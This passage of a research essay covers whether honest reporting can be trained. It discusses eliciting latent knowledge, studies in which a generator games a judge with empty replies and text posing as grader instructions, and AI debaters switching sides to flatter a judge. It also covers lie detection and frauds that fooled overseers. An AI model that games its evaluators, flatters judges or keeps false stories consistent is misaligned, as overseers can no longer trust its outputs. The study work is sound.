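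One possible reporter, the *direct translator*, uses the system's own model of the world to find the diamond and puts the answer into human terms. Another, the *human simulator*, predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. They give the same answers in all simple cases. If the robber tampers with the camera without leaving a visible trace, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. If the people labelling the training cases ever make a mistake, the simulator scores better in training because it makes the same mistake.

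The result here depends on which of the two rules training is more likely to produce, not on how many false answers exist. That likelihood may depend on which rule is simpler or faster to run.

Simplicity seems to favour the translator at first, but it may eventually favour the simulator. The simulator needs a whole model of how people understand the world, while the translator needs only to connect a few human concepts, such as "diamond", to the system's own. But this connection may become more complicated as the system's model grows, while the model of human beliefs stays the same size. If the system represents the world as atoms or fields, for example, it could take a very long set of instructions to work out from them how many people are in a room.

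Selecting for speed has a similar problem. The simulator has to work through a person's picture of the world to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse what the system has already computed. Yet if the training questions are easy, the simulator does a fixed amount of work, while the translator may have to search a model with, say, 10^13 parts. Harder questions would slow the simulator, but they help only if the translator can answer them with little computation. An encrypted message could be too hard for both. Christiano and colleagues think a clever choice of training questions might give the translator a large enough advantage, but they leave this open.

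They also suggest comparing answers across similar cases. Suppose two break-ins are almost identical, but a person can see the tampering in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that one is probably simulating a person. A reporter could learn to pass this kind of check too, though Christiano and colleagues say their argument for expecting this is far from conclusive.

Other proposals met similar objections. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the details of the system's internal state. A simulator could earn this reward by using those details as random numbers to choose among several stories that would all seem plausible to a person watching the video.

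Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two theorems about this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The first is that if the judge makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, any system that earns the highest possible reward in every situation must be predicting the judge instead of honestly reporting its beliefs. The second is that if the judge makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, a training method that doesn't favor any one of the systems that do perfectly in training over the others may still produce one that predicts the judge.

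The second theorem is close to the third premise of the counting argument, and it shows only that the bad outcome is possible, not how likely it is. Real training methods favour some rules over others, and it is unclear which of these two they favour.

A real model may also learn some of each. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trained a language model to review answers for signs of bad intentions. The example reviews came from a second model that could see only the answers, so the first model could have learned just to predict what an outsider would write. To estimate how much it did this, the researchers compared training on the model's own answers with training on another model's answers, where it had no knowledge of the original reasoning. They concluded that the model relied on clues visible to an outsider and on its own knowledge to a roughly similar degree.

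### Predicting which flaw a generator will exploit

If a generator's own habits matter as much as the judge's flaws, measuring both before training should show which flaw the generator will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this on mathematics problems with a small language model as the generator and seven other models as judges. The judges had the correct answer, but most still accepted some replies that contained no mathematics. The researchers studied 14 types of such replies, including stray punctuation, unsupported claims to be correct and text that posed as instructions to the grader. These are cruder than a convincing wrong solution, so the experiment is better evidence of how training finds a judge's flaws than of how persuasive a false argument can be.

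For each type of reply, they measured the generator's *propensity*, which is how often it produced that type before training, and the judge's false-positive rate. They call the product of these two rates the *exposure*. The generator wrote 256 replies at each training step, so at first it would earn about three rewards per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.6) from a type that it produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time. It would earn about one from a type that it produces only 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time.

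Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model belonged to any of the 14 types. The researchers therefore planted such replies by first training the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by empty replies. In three control runs without planted replies, the generator exploited no flaws in 300 steps. The experiment therefore shows which flaw a generator is likely to exploit first once it produces several kinds of bad reply, but not how often it would start producing them on its own.

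The generator exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, which included the controls. The first type it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only six and the highest propensity in only two. To check that the result didn't depend on planting so many bad replies, the researchers did six more runs with just two types, making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted one type would be exploited first and either propensity or the false-positive rate predicted the other. In all six runs, the generator first exploited the type that exposure predicted.

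A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the generator could exploit it. One judge had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong answers) of 97.9% on the generator's ordinary answers, yet the generator exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. A related judge with 93.3% accuracy was exploitable in only one of three. The more accurate judge graded real attempts better but was also more likely to accept some of the empty ones.

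All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, which the original model had solved about 17% of the time, and none on easier ones, which it had solved about 76% of the time. The judges accepted the empty replies equally often on both, but the training algorithm scores each reply against seven others to the same problem. If the judge accepts only one of the eight, that reply scores about 2.5. If it accepts six, each of them scores only about 0.5. On a hard problem, an empty reply that fools the judge is often the only accepted reply in its group, so training strengthens it much more than it would on an easier one. This adds to the problem in the worked example, where a judge's false positives did the most damage when right answers were rare.

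Exposure predicted only which type came first. In three of the six extra runs, the other planted type later replaced the first, and each time the judge accepted the replacement more often. The first type had an early advantage because of what the generator tended to produce at the start, but once that type filled most of the replies, its reward was little more than the average. A type with a higher acceptance rate could then overtake it, as long as the generator still produced that other type occasionally.

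## What it costs to keep a lie consistent

Unlike the empty replies that Lyu and colleagues planted, a false account of an evening has to agree with other statements. A man who was at a restaurant on Tuesday might tell an investigator that he stayed at home. She asks what he ate, whether he heard the neighbours' party and why his car was not outside. If he had been at home, he could answer from memory, and his answers would fit together without effort because they would all describe the same evening. Instead he has to invent each answer and make it agree with the ones he has already given, and with whatever the neighbours or the waiter might tell her.

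This extra work is the *consistency cost* of a lie. If it grows with every question, then after enough questions, telling the truth could become the easier way to convince the judge.

### How many checks a false story survives

If each check catches a false story 10% of the time, and the checks are independent, the story survives n checks with probability 0.9^n. That is about 48% after seven checks, 12% after 20 and 0.5% after 50. A judge who is unlikely to catch a lie with any one check could therefore still catch most false stories by running many checks.

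True stories fail checks too, because honest people misremember what they ate. If a true story fails each check 2% of the time, only 67% of true stories pass all 20. Passing all 20 still multiplies the odds that a story is true by about 5.5 (67/12), but a judge who rejects every story that fails a check also rejects a third of the true ones.

The calculation breaks down when the checks are correlated. Suppose half of all false stories are careless, and each check has a 20% chance of catching one of them. The other half are well prepared and never caught. The average is still 10% per check, but about 51% of the false stories survive 20 checks, and nearly all of the survivors are the prepared ones. In general, if q is the chance that a check catches a particular story, the share that survives n checks is the average of (1 − q)^n across all stories. This share is never lower than the simple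 calculation gives, and it can be much higher.

Liars can also choose claims that nobody can check. If the investigator can check the answers to only three of her 20 questions, the man avoids being caught 73% of the time.

People do seem to lie this way. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021), a meta-analysis, found across 28 comparisons that truth tellers gave more checkable details than liars, by an average of about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49). If both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen truth teller gives more checkable details than a randomly chosen liar about 64% of the time. The difference was larger for alibis and smaller when participants had an incentive to appear credible. The second result is a bad sign for AI training, where the generator always has such an incentive.

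### What lying costs people

*Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) suggests that lying might be hard work because liars have to make up a story, avoid contradicting themselves or what the listener knows, keep the truth in mind without letting it slip out, and watch how the listener reacts. The paper pools 114 studies, with 3,307 participants, in which a computer timed people's answers. In one common design, participants lie when a question appears in blue and tell the truth when it appears in yellow.

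Lies took 115 milliseconds longer than truths on average. The effect size (d) was 1.26, or 1.05 after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results. It compares each person's lies with the same person's truths, so 1.05 means that roughly 85% of people were slower when they lied. None of the 114 studies found that lying was significantly faster.

But these experiments measure only part of the effort of keeping a lie consistent, because a one-word lie about one's own name doesn't have to fit into a story. Some of the delay seems to come from holding back the truth. In an experiment that Suchotzki and colleagues describe, people used a game controller to point at true or false answers, and when they lied, their arms first moved towards the true one.

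*Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* describes an experiment by the psychologist Aldert Vrij and his colleagues in which pairs of people lied or told the truth about having had lunch together. All the pairs had time to prepare, but interviewers asked about details they were unlikely to have rehearsed, such as who arrived first and who sat closest to the door. Inconsistent answers helped observers identify the liars. Two liars who each guess who arrived first will agree half the time, but they will agree on all of five such questions only about 3% of the time. Honest pairs sometimes disagree too, because few people remember who sat closest to the door.

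What Vrij calls the cognitive approach to lie detection uses three techniques: asking unexpected questions, encouraging people to say more, and making the interview more demanding, for example by adding a second task. *A cognitive approach to lie detection* (Vrij, Fisher and Blank, 2017) found that these techniques led to 71% correct classifications, more than standard interviews did.

More demanding interviews are based on the idea that lying already takes effort, which leaves liars with less mental capacity to spare. Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?*, which pooled 21 experiments with 792 participants.

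| | Average time for a true answer | Average time for a lie | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 1,019 ms | 1,205 ms | 186 ms |
| Extra mental load | 1,054 ms | 1,201 ms | 147 ms |

The mental load of a second task slowed true answers and left the speed of lies almost unchanged. Verschuere and colleagues suggest that the load made the true answer harder to retrieve. Unexpected questions look like a more promising way to detect lies, because they force a liar to extend the invented story, while a second task also burdens people who are telling the truth.

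### Why judges miss a cost that liars pay

*Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled research on 24,483 people who tried to distinguish lies from truths without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They believed 61% of the truths and 53% of the lies. When such a judge believes a statement, the odds that it is true rise by a factor of only 61/53, or about 1.15.

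A computer can do much better. *Memory-Based Deception Detection* describes a study in which participants committed a mock crime and then said whether they recognised various words, some of them details of the crime. The researchers correctly classified 89% of the guilty participants from their response times alone.

The computer timed many answers precisely and compared each person's responses to crime details with the same person's responses to irrelevant words, whereas a listener usually hears each answer once, from someone whose normal speed she doesn't know. In two older meta-analyses of interviews, liars were slower to answer by only 0.02 and 0.13 standard deviations, although many of those studies used stopwatches and timed only a handful of answers.

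Liars can also disguise the delay, for instance by slowing down their truthful answers. When participants knew how a timed test worked or how to beat it, Suchotzki and colleagues found an effect of only 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. Signs of strain are also ambiguous, because an honest person may be afraid of not being believed. Shakespeare's Othello mistakes Desdemona's distress for proof of her guilt.

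Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, asked 246 people which of 17 features of a statement distinguish liars from truth tellers. Earlier research had found ten of these features useful. As a group, the participants recognised only two of the ten, but those were the two that matter most here: liars' stories are less coherent and contain more inconsistencies.

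Judges with more accurate beliefs about what to look for gave true stories slightly higher credibility ratings (a correlation of 0.14), but they did not give false stories lower ones (0.01). However, the liars had little to keep consistent, because the stories lasted only about 95 seconds and the judges could not ask questions.

Judges do better when the interview is designed to expose lies and they are told what to look for. In *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?*, Mac Giolla and Luke (2020) pooled studies of people judging Vrij's kind of interview. Average accuracy was 60%, but correcting for publication bias lowered it to 55%, which is not clearly better than guessing. Observers without guidance scored 52%, and those who knew which cues to focus on scored 76%. The 76% may be too high, because Mac Giolla and Luke found signs of publication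 bias and little research on liars who use countermeasures.

Judges sometimes do better by ignoring the speaker's behaviour. Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013), in *Overlooking the Obvious*, told some judges about each speaker's incentive to lie. These judges were almost always right, even though the speakers' behaviour did not reveal who was lying. The experimenters had created an incentive that predicted who would lie, so judges elsewhere should not expect to do as well.

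### When the listener expects exaggeration

A cost that the judge cannot see may still limit what a liar is willing to claim. The economist Navin Kartik models this in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008). A sender knows some quality t, between 0 and 1, and wants a receiver to think it is higher. The receiver sees only the sender's claim m. Making the claim costs the sender

k × C(m, t),

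where k measures how costly lying is in general. In the simplest version C = (m − t)^2, so the truth costs nothing and exaggerating by 0.2 costs four times as much as exaggerating by 0.1. The cost could come from the risk of a fine, the work of falsifying records or a dislike of lying.

In the equilibria that Kartik studies, almost everyone exaggerates, yet the receiver is not systematically wrong. In a simplified example, job applicants rate themselves from 0 to 100, and those in the middle add 10 points. The employer knows this and subtracts 10. An applicant who deserves 60 and reports 60 will be taken for a 50, so she has to exaggerate to be judged correctly. Applicants near the top run out of room to exaggerate, so the best ones all make the same highest claims and the employer cannot tell them apart.

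When the cost of lying, k, is very large, claims are close to the truth. As k approaches zero, exaggeration becomes extreme, many more senders make the same top claims, and the receiver learns less. Raising the cost of lying therefore makes claims more informative, even if people still lie.

This works only if the receiver knows the sender's motives and costs and can work out how much to discount the claim. A credulous receiver would be fooled. Discounting also works better for a boast than for an answer to a mathematics problem, because a judge who suspects that 128 is wrong cannot infer from that alone that the right answer is 704.

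Kartik's lying costs also rise with the size of the lie, but the cost of keeping a lie consistent often doesn't. If a diner claims he left the restaurant at eight instead of nine, his receipt may contradict him. If he claims he spent the whole evening at home with a book, the lie is bigger but may contradict nothing the investigator can find.

### Whether the cost binds a machine

Much of what makes lying hard for people should be less of a problem for a language model. It can process the whole conversation again before each answer, so it can more easily keep track of its earlier claims. Writing a word of a false sentence also takes no more computation than writing a word of a true one. A model can therefore keep a long story consistent with itself more easily than a person can, and some human fraudsters have done so for years.

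Memory and fluency do much less to make a story agree with outside facts. In the prime-counting game, a debater with a perfect memory who starts with a false total will still end up claiming that a composite number such as 15 is prime. Greater knowledge might help a model choose lies that nobody can check, but the rules of that game don't allow it to choose its lies.

A model that doesn't keep track of the truth avoids the effort of keeping a lie consistent. Like Frankfurt's bullshitter, it has no true version to remember and hold back. The same would apply to a model that had lost the ability to recognise its own fabrications. Its claims can still fail a check, but training can find ones that pass by trial and error. If a false story has a 12% chance of surviving the judge's 20 checks, a generator that tries 20 unrelated stories has about a 93% chance that at least one survives. Training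 can then reinforce that story, even though the generator never planned a consistent lie.

A judge can also make a lie harder to keep consistent by questioning copies of the model separately. In *Writeup*, a report on work at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to get correct answers from experts when the evaluator is not an expert. In their debates, a dishonest debater could use an ambiguous term and decide what it meant only after hearing the opponent's objection. Their solution was *cross-examination*, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater that has not seen the later part of the debate. The copy can say what the term meant if the debater had a definite meaning from the start, but otherwise it has to guess which meaning the debater will later need.

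Cross-examination can also expose a contradiction between topics. Suppose a debater defends an inventor's claim that a box produces endless electricity. A copy of the debater that is asked only about physics, and doesn't know why the question matters, may answer that no such machine is possible.

This is similar to interviewing the lunch partners separately, but copies of a model have more in common than two people do. They have learned the same things and may invent the same detail without communicating, so one copy's answer is not an independent check on another's. Cross-examination also can't catch a mistake that every copy makes. If the model always reaches 128 in the letter problem, its copies will agree on 128.

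### Debaters who argue against their own beliefs

If holding back a belief is hard for a model too, it should argue less persuasively for a position it doesn't hold. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They chose questions without an agreed answer, many of them moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked each model every question five times and then reworded it. They dropped the question if any model's answer changed with the wording, which left 145 of the original 300.

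The models then debated each other with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. In the main format, both sides wrote their arguments at the same time, and each model argued for both positions. The researchers gave each model separate Elo scores, the kind used to rank chess players, for arguing with and against its own belief. When they argued for what they believed, all four models scored higher in debate and won more often in consultancy.

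In another part of the experiment, the models chose which side to defend after reading a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with them. They often abandoned their own position for the one the judge seemed to prefer, which they rarely did without such a description. The models apparently treated flattering the judge as a better strategy than defending their own position. But the description was fictional, and the researchers had told the actual judge to be objective. Arguments aimed at a vengeful judge, for example, may have failed because the actual judge wasn't vengeful.

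The judge's own opinions could also explain the main result. On an average question, about 84% of its verdicts favoured the same side, whichever models were arguing. If the judge and the debaters mostly share the same moral views, a model that argues for its own belief is usually also arguing for the judge's. Nearly any debater, whatever its beliefs, would find it easier to argue that a student should not cheat in an exam than that he should. Comparing two debaters with opposite beliefs who defend the same position would help separate these explanations.

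In a further test, though, Carro and colleagues gave a different model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments by the same debater on the same question, one for the debater's own belief and one against it. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the argument against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, which can look better, but they caution that findings about human liars may not apply to AI systems. If they are right, the extra effort of lying may sometimes make a false argument more convincing.

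## Frauds that convinced expert overseers

Most of the liars in these experiments had to keep a story consistent for only a few minutes, but some fraudsters have deceived professional overseers for years. After the frauds collapsed, official investigators recorded what the overseers had known and which checks they had skipped.

### Madoff's unverified trades

Bernard Madoff, a New York broker who had chaired the Nasdaq stock market, ran a Ponzi scheme, paying older clients with money from newer ones. He told clients that he bought shares in large companies and limited the risk with options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price. The clients' statements showed steady gains year after year.

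The false client statements took less ingenuity than one might expect. Madoff's deputy, Frank DiPascali, admitted in court in 2009 that he had used past share prices to invent trades. Someone who knows last month's prices can pick good days to buy and sell, and every price on the client's statement will match the public record.

A real trade involves another party and leaves records outside the investor's own firm. The Depository Trust Company (DTC), for example, keeps central accounts of who holds US shares. Madoff could make his statements agree with each other and with past prices, but he could not make shares appear in DTC's accounts without buying them.

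The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates investment firms and can demand their records. Its inspector general, H. David Kotz, investigated how it had missed Madoff's fraud. In the *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), he told a Senate committee that the SEC had received six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008. The agency carried out two investigations and three examinations, but it never verified Madoff's trades with an independent third party.

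The complaints already contained much of the analysis the SEC needed. One came from Harry Markopolos, an analyst who first studied Madoff because his employer wanted to match Madoff's returns. The 2005 version, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs. SEC examiners also found emails in which employees of another firm explained step by step why Madoff's options trades could not be real. The employees wrote that the exchanges did not trade enough options, and that it was inconceivable that he had found anyone to trade that many with him privately.

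The SEC came close to uncovering Madoff's fraud several times. In 1992, examiners got DTC's records from Madoff instead of from DTC. In 2004 and 2005, two offices examined him at the same time, and one team learned about the other from Madoff himself. One team drafted a letter asking the NASD, the brokers' self-regulatory body, for independent trading data, but never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review. In the other examination, an assistant director wrote to an institution that Madoff claimed to use for settling his trades. It replied that his account had shown no activity in the period. The assistant director did not follow up, and the examiners testified that they never saw the reply. Later, investigators asked the NASD whether Madoff held any options on a certain date. They learned that he held none and took no further steps.

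Madoff expected a simple check to expose him. In 2006, he gave investigators his DTC account number and assumed they would call on Monday morning, but nobody did. "I thought it was the end, game over," he said later, according to the ABA Journal.

Kotz found no evidence that personal connections or senior officials had influenced the examinations. The teams were relatively inexperienced and focused on front-running (trading ahead of clients' orders). A review published by the SEC (2009) found that its examiners had not understood how Madoff supposedly executed and settled his trades. They caught him in contradictions, but often just asked him to explain and accepted implausible answers.

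When investors hesitated, Madoff told them that the SEC had examined his firm, so one judge's mistake made the next judge easier to convince. Other investors noticed the same warning signs as the SEC and stayed away, though they had no power to demand records.

No overseer exposed Madoff's fraud. During the 2008 financial crisis, clients asked for about $7 billion back. Madoff did not have it, and he confessed in December.

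### Schön's repeated noise

Jan Hendrik Schön was a physicist at Bell Labs, an industrial research laboratory. Between 1998 and 2001 he produced a paper every eight days on average. He reported breakthroughs including a superconducting plastic and a transistor made from a single molecule. His work was overseen by his managers, his co-authors and the referees of journals such as *Science* and *Nature*, some of whom knew at least as much about the subject as he did.

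Bell Labs set up a committee in May 2002 to investigate. *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) found misconduct in 16 of 24 allegations. Schön had used the same data to represent different materials or devices, sometimes copying a whole data set and sometimes part of a single curve. He had also presented the output of mathematical formulas as measurements. Any of this would have taken far less time than building and measuring a device. He admitted many of the substitutions but said he had made them to show more convincingly something he had really observed.

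A colleague could probably have exposed Schön by asking to watch a measurement, but no co-author or other colleague witnessed any of the most important results. Others prepared the starting materials, and he did almost all of the remaining work alone. By the time the committee asked for evidence, he had deleted nearly all the raw data, reportedly because his old computer lacked memory, and the working devices had broken or been thrown away. Other laboratories could not repeat his results, but an attempt to repeat a difficult experiment can also fail because the second laboratory has worse samples or less skill.

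Noise, the small random variation in any real measurement, exposed his fraud. Suppose a graph has 20 points, and noise could move each point to any of ten equally likely readings. The chance that a second experiment would produce exactly the same noise is 1 in 10^20. If two graphs have identical noise, they almost certainly come from the same data, even if they supposedly describe different materials.

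A referee who read only one of the papers could not have noticed this. It took comparing graphs from different papers, and 100 graphs make 4,950 pairs. But one figure showed identical curves several times as measurements of the superconducting plastic, and the referees of that paper could have spotted them.

Managers at Bell Labs knew about some problems with Schön's work in the autumn of 2001 but blamed them on sloppiness and poor record-keeping, according to Physics Today's *Investigation finds that one Lucent physicist engaged in scientific misconduct*. *Bell Labs physicist fired for misconduct* (Durrani, 2002) reports that in the spring of 2002, physicists at other institutions noticed similar graphs in three of Schön's papers, two in *Science* and one in *Nature*. Two of these physicists, Lydia Sohn at Princeton and Paul McEuen at Cornell, also worked on very small electronic devices.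 Bell Labs fired Schön that September.

The committee cleared all the co-authors of misconduct. It had more trouble deciding whether they should have checked his work, because science had no clear, widely accepted standard for how far collaborators may trust each other.

Schön's matching graphs are weak evidence that lies are hard to keep consistent. A short computer program could easily have added fresh random noise to every curve, and the graphs would no longer have matched. Schön was careless, and a more careful fraudster might have lasted longer.

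### Wirecard's missing bank confirmation

Wirecard was a German payments company in the DAX, the index of the country's leading companies. It reported large profits from partner firms that processed card payments for it, mainly in Asia. It told its auditor, the accounting firm EY, that a trustee in Singapore held much of the money for it in escrow accounts. The amount supposedly reached €1.9 billion by June 2020, but the money did not exist.

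The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) reports that the trustee, who was supposed to be holding about €150 million, told EY in writing that year that he held no money for Wirecard. When EY asked for clarification, Wirecard's head of accounting replied that the trustee had meant only "direct cash", not "trustee cash", and that a second confirmation would surely follow. The second confirmation arrived the same day. A senior finance employee later told prosecutors that they did not know what "direct cash" meant.

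Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard executive who became the prosecution's main witness, told the court that he later forged bank statements for the trustee to pass on to EY. Forging a statement for €1 billion takes no more work than forging one for €150 million, so the fraud could grow without making the paperwork much harder.

The obvious check was to ask OCBC, the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money. EY did not contact OCBC from 2016 to 2018, according to people with first-hand knowledge cited in The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. EY relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard. It has said that Singapore's bank secrecy laws required it to rely on the trustee, but if the trustee had really held the money, he could presumably have authorised the bank to confirm it. Bloomberg News' *EY’s Wirecard Audits Faulted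 by German Parliament Investigator* reports, citing a person familiar with the findings, that the parliament's special investigator also listed about 11 occasions on which EY failed to take steps that might have uncovered the fraud.

In October 2019, after the *Financial Times* reported on suspicious customers and profits, Wirecard's supervisory board hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) concluded that the firm could neither confirm nor rule out the partner revenues for 2016 to 2018. For about €1 billion of payments into the escrow accounts, KPMG had only the trustee's confirmations as evidence, and the trustee had stopped answering enquiries.

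Much of the paperwork was consistent. KPMG could at least partly check the partners' statements against their contracts for about 75% of the revenue. It also received more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019 and had found no significant reason to doubt them, though its analysis was unfinished. But a partner's statement can match that partner's contract even if no customer paid.

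KPMG also received contradictory evidence. Wirecard told KPMG that nobody had kept formal minutes of its quarterly meetings with the partners in 2016 and 2017. Four days before KPMG completed its report, EY supplied minutes for those years. KPMG did not check whether documents that arrived so late were authentic. The day after the report's date, Wirecard's *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) announced that the audit had found no incriminating evidence of forged accounts.

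The financial regulator, BaFin, suspected Wirecard's critics, some of whom were short sellers (investors who borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price). FDP, Linke and Grüne's *Sondervotum* (2021), a draft dissenting report by three opposition parties in the parliamentary inquiry, describes how Munich prosecutors passed on an unchecked story from Wirecard that *Financial Times* journalists had tried to bribe the news agency Bloomberg to join their campaign against the company. BaFin banned short selling of Wirecard shares and filed criminal complaints against *Financial Times* journalists. The three parties blame EY for trusting Wirecard's explanations instead of demanding solid proof, but they also blame BaFin and the prosecutors for believing that Wirecard was the victim.

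In June 2020, two Philippine banks that were by then supposed to hold the money said the documents confirming it were fake. EY refused to approve Wirecard's accounts, and the company filed for insolvency within days. Markus Braun, its former chief executive, denies wrongdoing and says he was a victim of the fraud. The judges at his trial called that claim baseless in September 2026, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reports that they plan to rule on him and two co-defendants on 14 January.

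Theranos, an American blood-testing company, also survived by avoiding a simple comparison. It claimed that its own machine could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood, but it secretly ran most of them on other manufacturers' machines. A consultant to Walgreens, the pharmacy chain that offered the tests in its shops, proposed sending samples from the same patients to Theranos and to an ordinary laboratory. Walgreens did not insist on the comparison, partly because it feared losing the deal to a competitor. John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal* exposed the company in 2015 with help from former employees. He also had his own blood tested by Theranos and by an ordinary laboratory, and got different results. In 2022, a jury convicted the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

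### Trust, effort and incentives

Most of these overseers knew enough to catch the fraud. Auditors know how to confirm a bank balance, and Schön's co-authors knew how to measure a transistor. The SEC is a partial exception, because Madoff understood trading much better than the junior staff who examined him. But they did not need his knowledge to write to DTC, or to see that an account with no activity was a bad sign.

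A more common problem was that the overseers got their evidence through the person they were checking. SEC examiners got DTC's records from Madoff, EY got bank statements from the trustee, and Schön's co-authors saw data that he had already processed. Checks like these are correlated, so if one person controls all the documents, checking 20 of them may be little better than checking one.

Each missing check would have taken little work, but an overseer of many honest people has to repeat it many times. Suppose a check takes ten hours and one firm in 100 is fraudulent. Finding one fraud then takes about 1,000 hours, and the other 99 firms may resent the suspicion. If a detailed complaint raises the chance of fraud to one in three, finding a fraud takes about 30 hours. Skipping a check on a firm with a good reputation is therefore understandable, but much less so after a complaint like Markopolos's.

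Overseers may also lose something by finding a fraud. A company pays its own auditor, and co-authors share the credit for a discovery. The SEC's staff had no such stake in Madoff's success, but an examiner can avoid work by closing a case instead of sending a letter and dealing with the reply.

The people who did find the flaws often had something to gain. Markopolos was trying to compete with Madoff, short sellers stood to profit if Wirecard's shares fell, and the journalists had a story to publish. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees, the media and industry regulators played important roles in detection, which did not rely on investors, auditors or the SEC. People were more likely to expose a fraud if they had access to information or could earn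 a financial reward. This suggests that Wirecard's short sellers may be less typical than the employees who talked about Theranos.

Short sellers profit when a share price falls, even if their accusations are false, so they have a motive to invent flaws as well as to find them. BaFin was right not to take accusations against Wirecard on trust, but it then believed Wirecard's accusations against the journalists.

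Explaining a flaw to overseers did not always convince them. Markopolos sent his complaint about Madoff in three versions over five years, and Kotz found that the investigators who handled the last one quickly became sceptical of it and turned down Markopolos's offers of more evidence. The argument that truth has an advantage requires the judge to recognise a flaw once an opponent has shown it, but these investigators had a written explanation of the flaw and did not recognise it.

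### The frauds that nobody finds

These frauds are a misleading sample because they were all discovered. Nobody writes an official report about a lie that holds up, so these cases don't show that lies always collapse. A manager who invents €10 million of sales in a bad quarter may earn enough in the next one to cover the gap, leaving nothing to find.

The sample is also biased in the opposite direction. Investigators write long reports about frauds that fooled overseers for years, but few people hear about those an auditor stopped in the first week. The cases can show how overseers fail, but we cannot estimate a false-positive rate from them.

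*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates the amount of undetected corporate fraud. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large US companies until it collapsed after the fraud at its client Enron, an energy company. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists, short sellers and investors had reason to look at these companies more closely. If this scrutiny exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, fraud should have emerged more often at Andersen's former clients than at other companies.

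They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the new scrutiny could not have deterred it. For example, about 14.4% of the former Andersen clients had to correct their accounts for reasons other than clerical errors, compared with 4.9% of the other companies. If both groups had misstated their accounts equally often, and if all the misstatements at the Andersen clients came out, the share that normally comes out is

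4.9 ÷ 14.4 ≈ 0.34.

They repeated this with three other measures:

| Type of misconduct | Cases | Estimated share normally detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud that auditors exposed | 21 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 59 | 52% |

Their best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. It combines the first two rows, because new auditors were most likely to uncover those kinds of misconduct. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing this by 0.33 suggests that about 10% of large companies were committing securities fraud, and that two-thirds of it would normally go undiscovered.

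The first assumption is fairly well supported. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that, before the collapse, Andersen's clients were more fraudulent than other companies. The difference in corrected accounts also disappeared in 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded. The second assumption is probably false, because some frauds must have gone undetected even under this scrutiny. If so, the true share of frauds detected is lower than 33%.

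However, the estimate could be wrong in the other direction. A new auditor afraid of becoming the next Andersen may insist on correcting doubtful accounting that another auditor would reasonably accept. Some of the extra cases would then be changes of judgment, not hidden frauds. Counting only the frauds that auditors exposed avoids some of this problem, but there were just 21 such cases, seven of them at former Andersen clients. Dyck and colleagues also use "fraud" loosely, because the lawsuits ended in settlements and no court ruled on whether anyone had intended to deceive.

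Even with these doubts, it is hard to argue that frauds nearly always come out. It is also hard to argue that most liars succeed, since the same estimate implies that about 90% of large companies committed no securities fraud in a given year.

### Whether honesty would have been cheaper

All of these people could easily have been honest, but honest reports would not have won them the approval they wanted. Clients would not have given Madoff billions of dollars if he had reported ordinary returns. *Science* and *Nature*, which rarely publish failed experiments, would probably have rejected a paper from Schön saying that his transistor did not work.

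This comparison differs from the truth advantage, which assumes equal effort on both sides. Producing a real single-molecule transistor might have taken Schön decades or been impossible, while copying a curve took him minutes. Someone who cannot reach 704 in the letter problem is in the same position.

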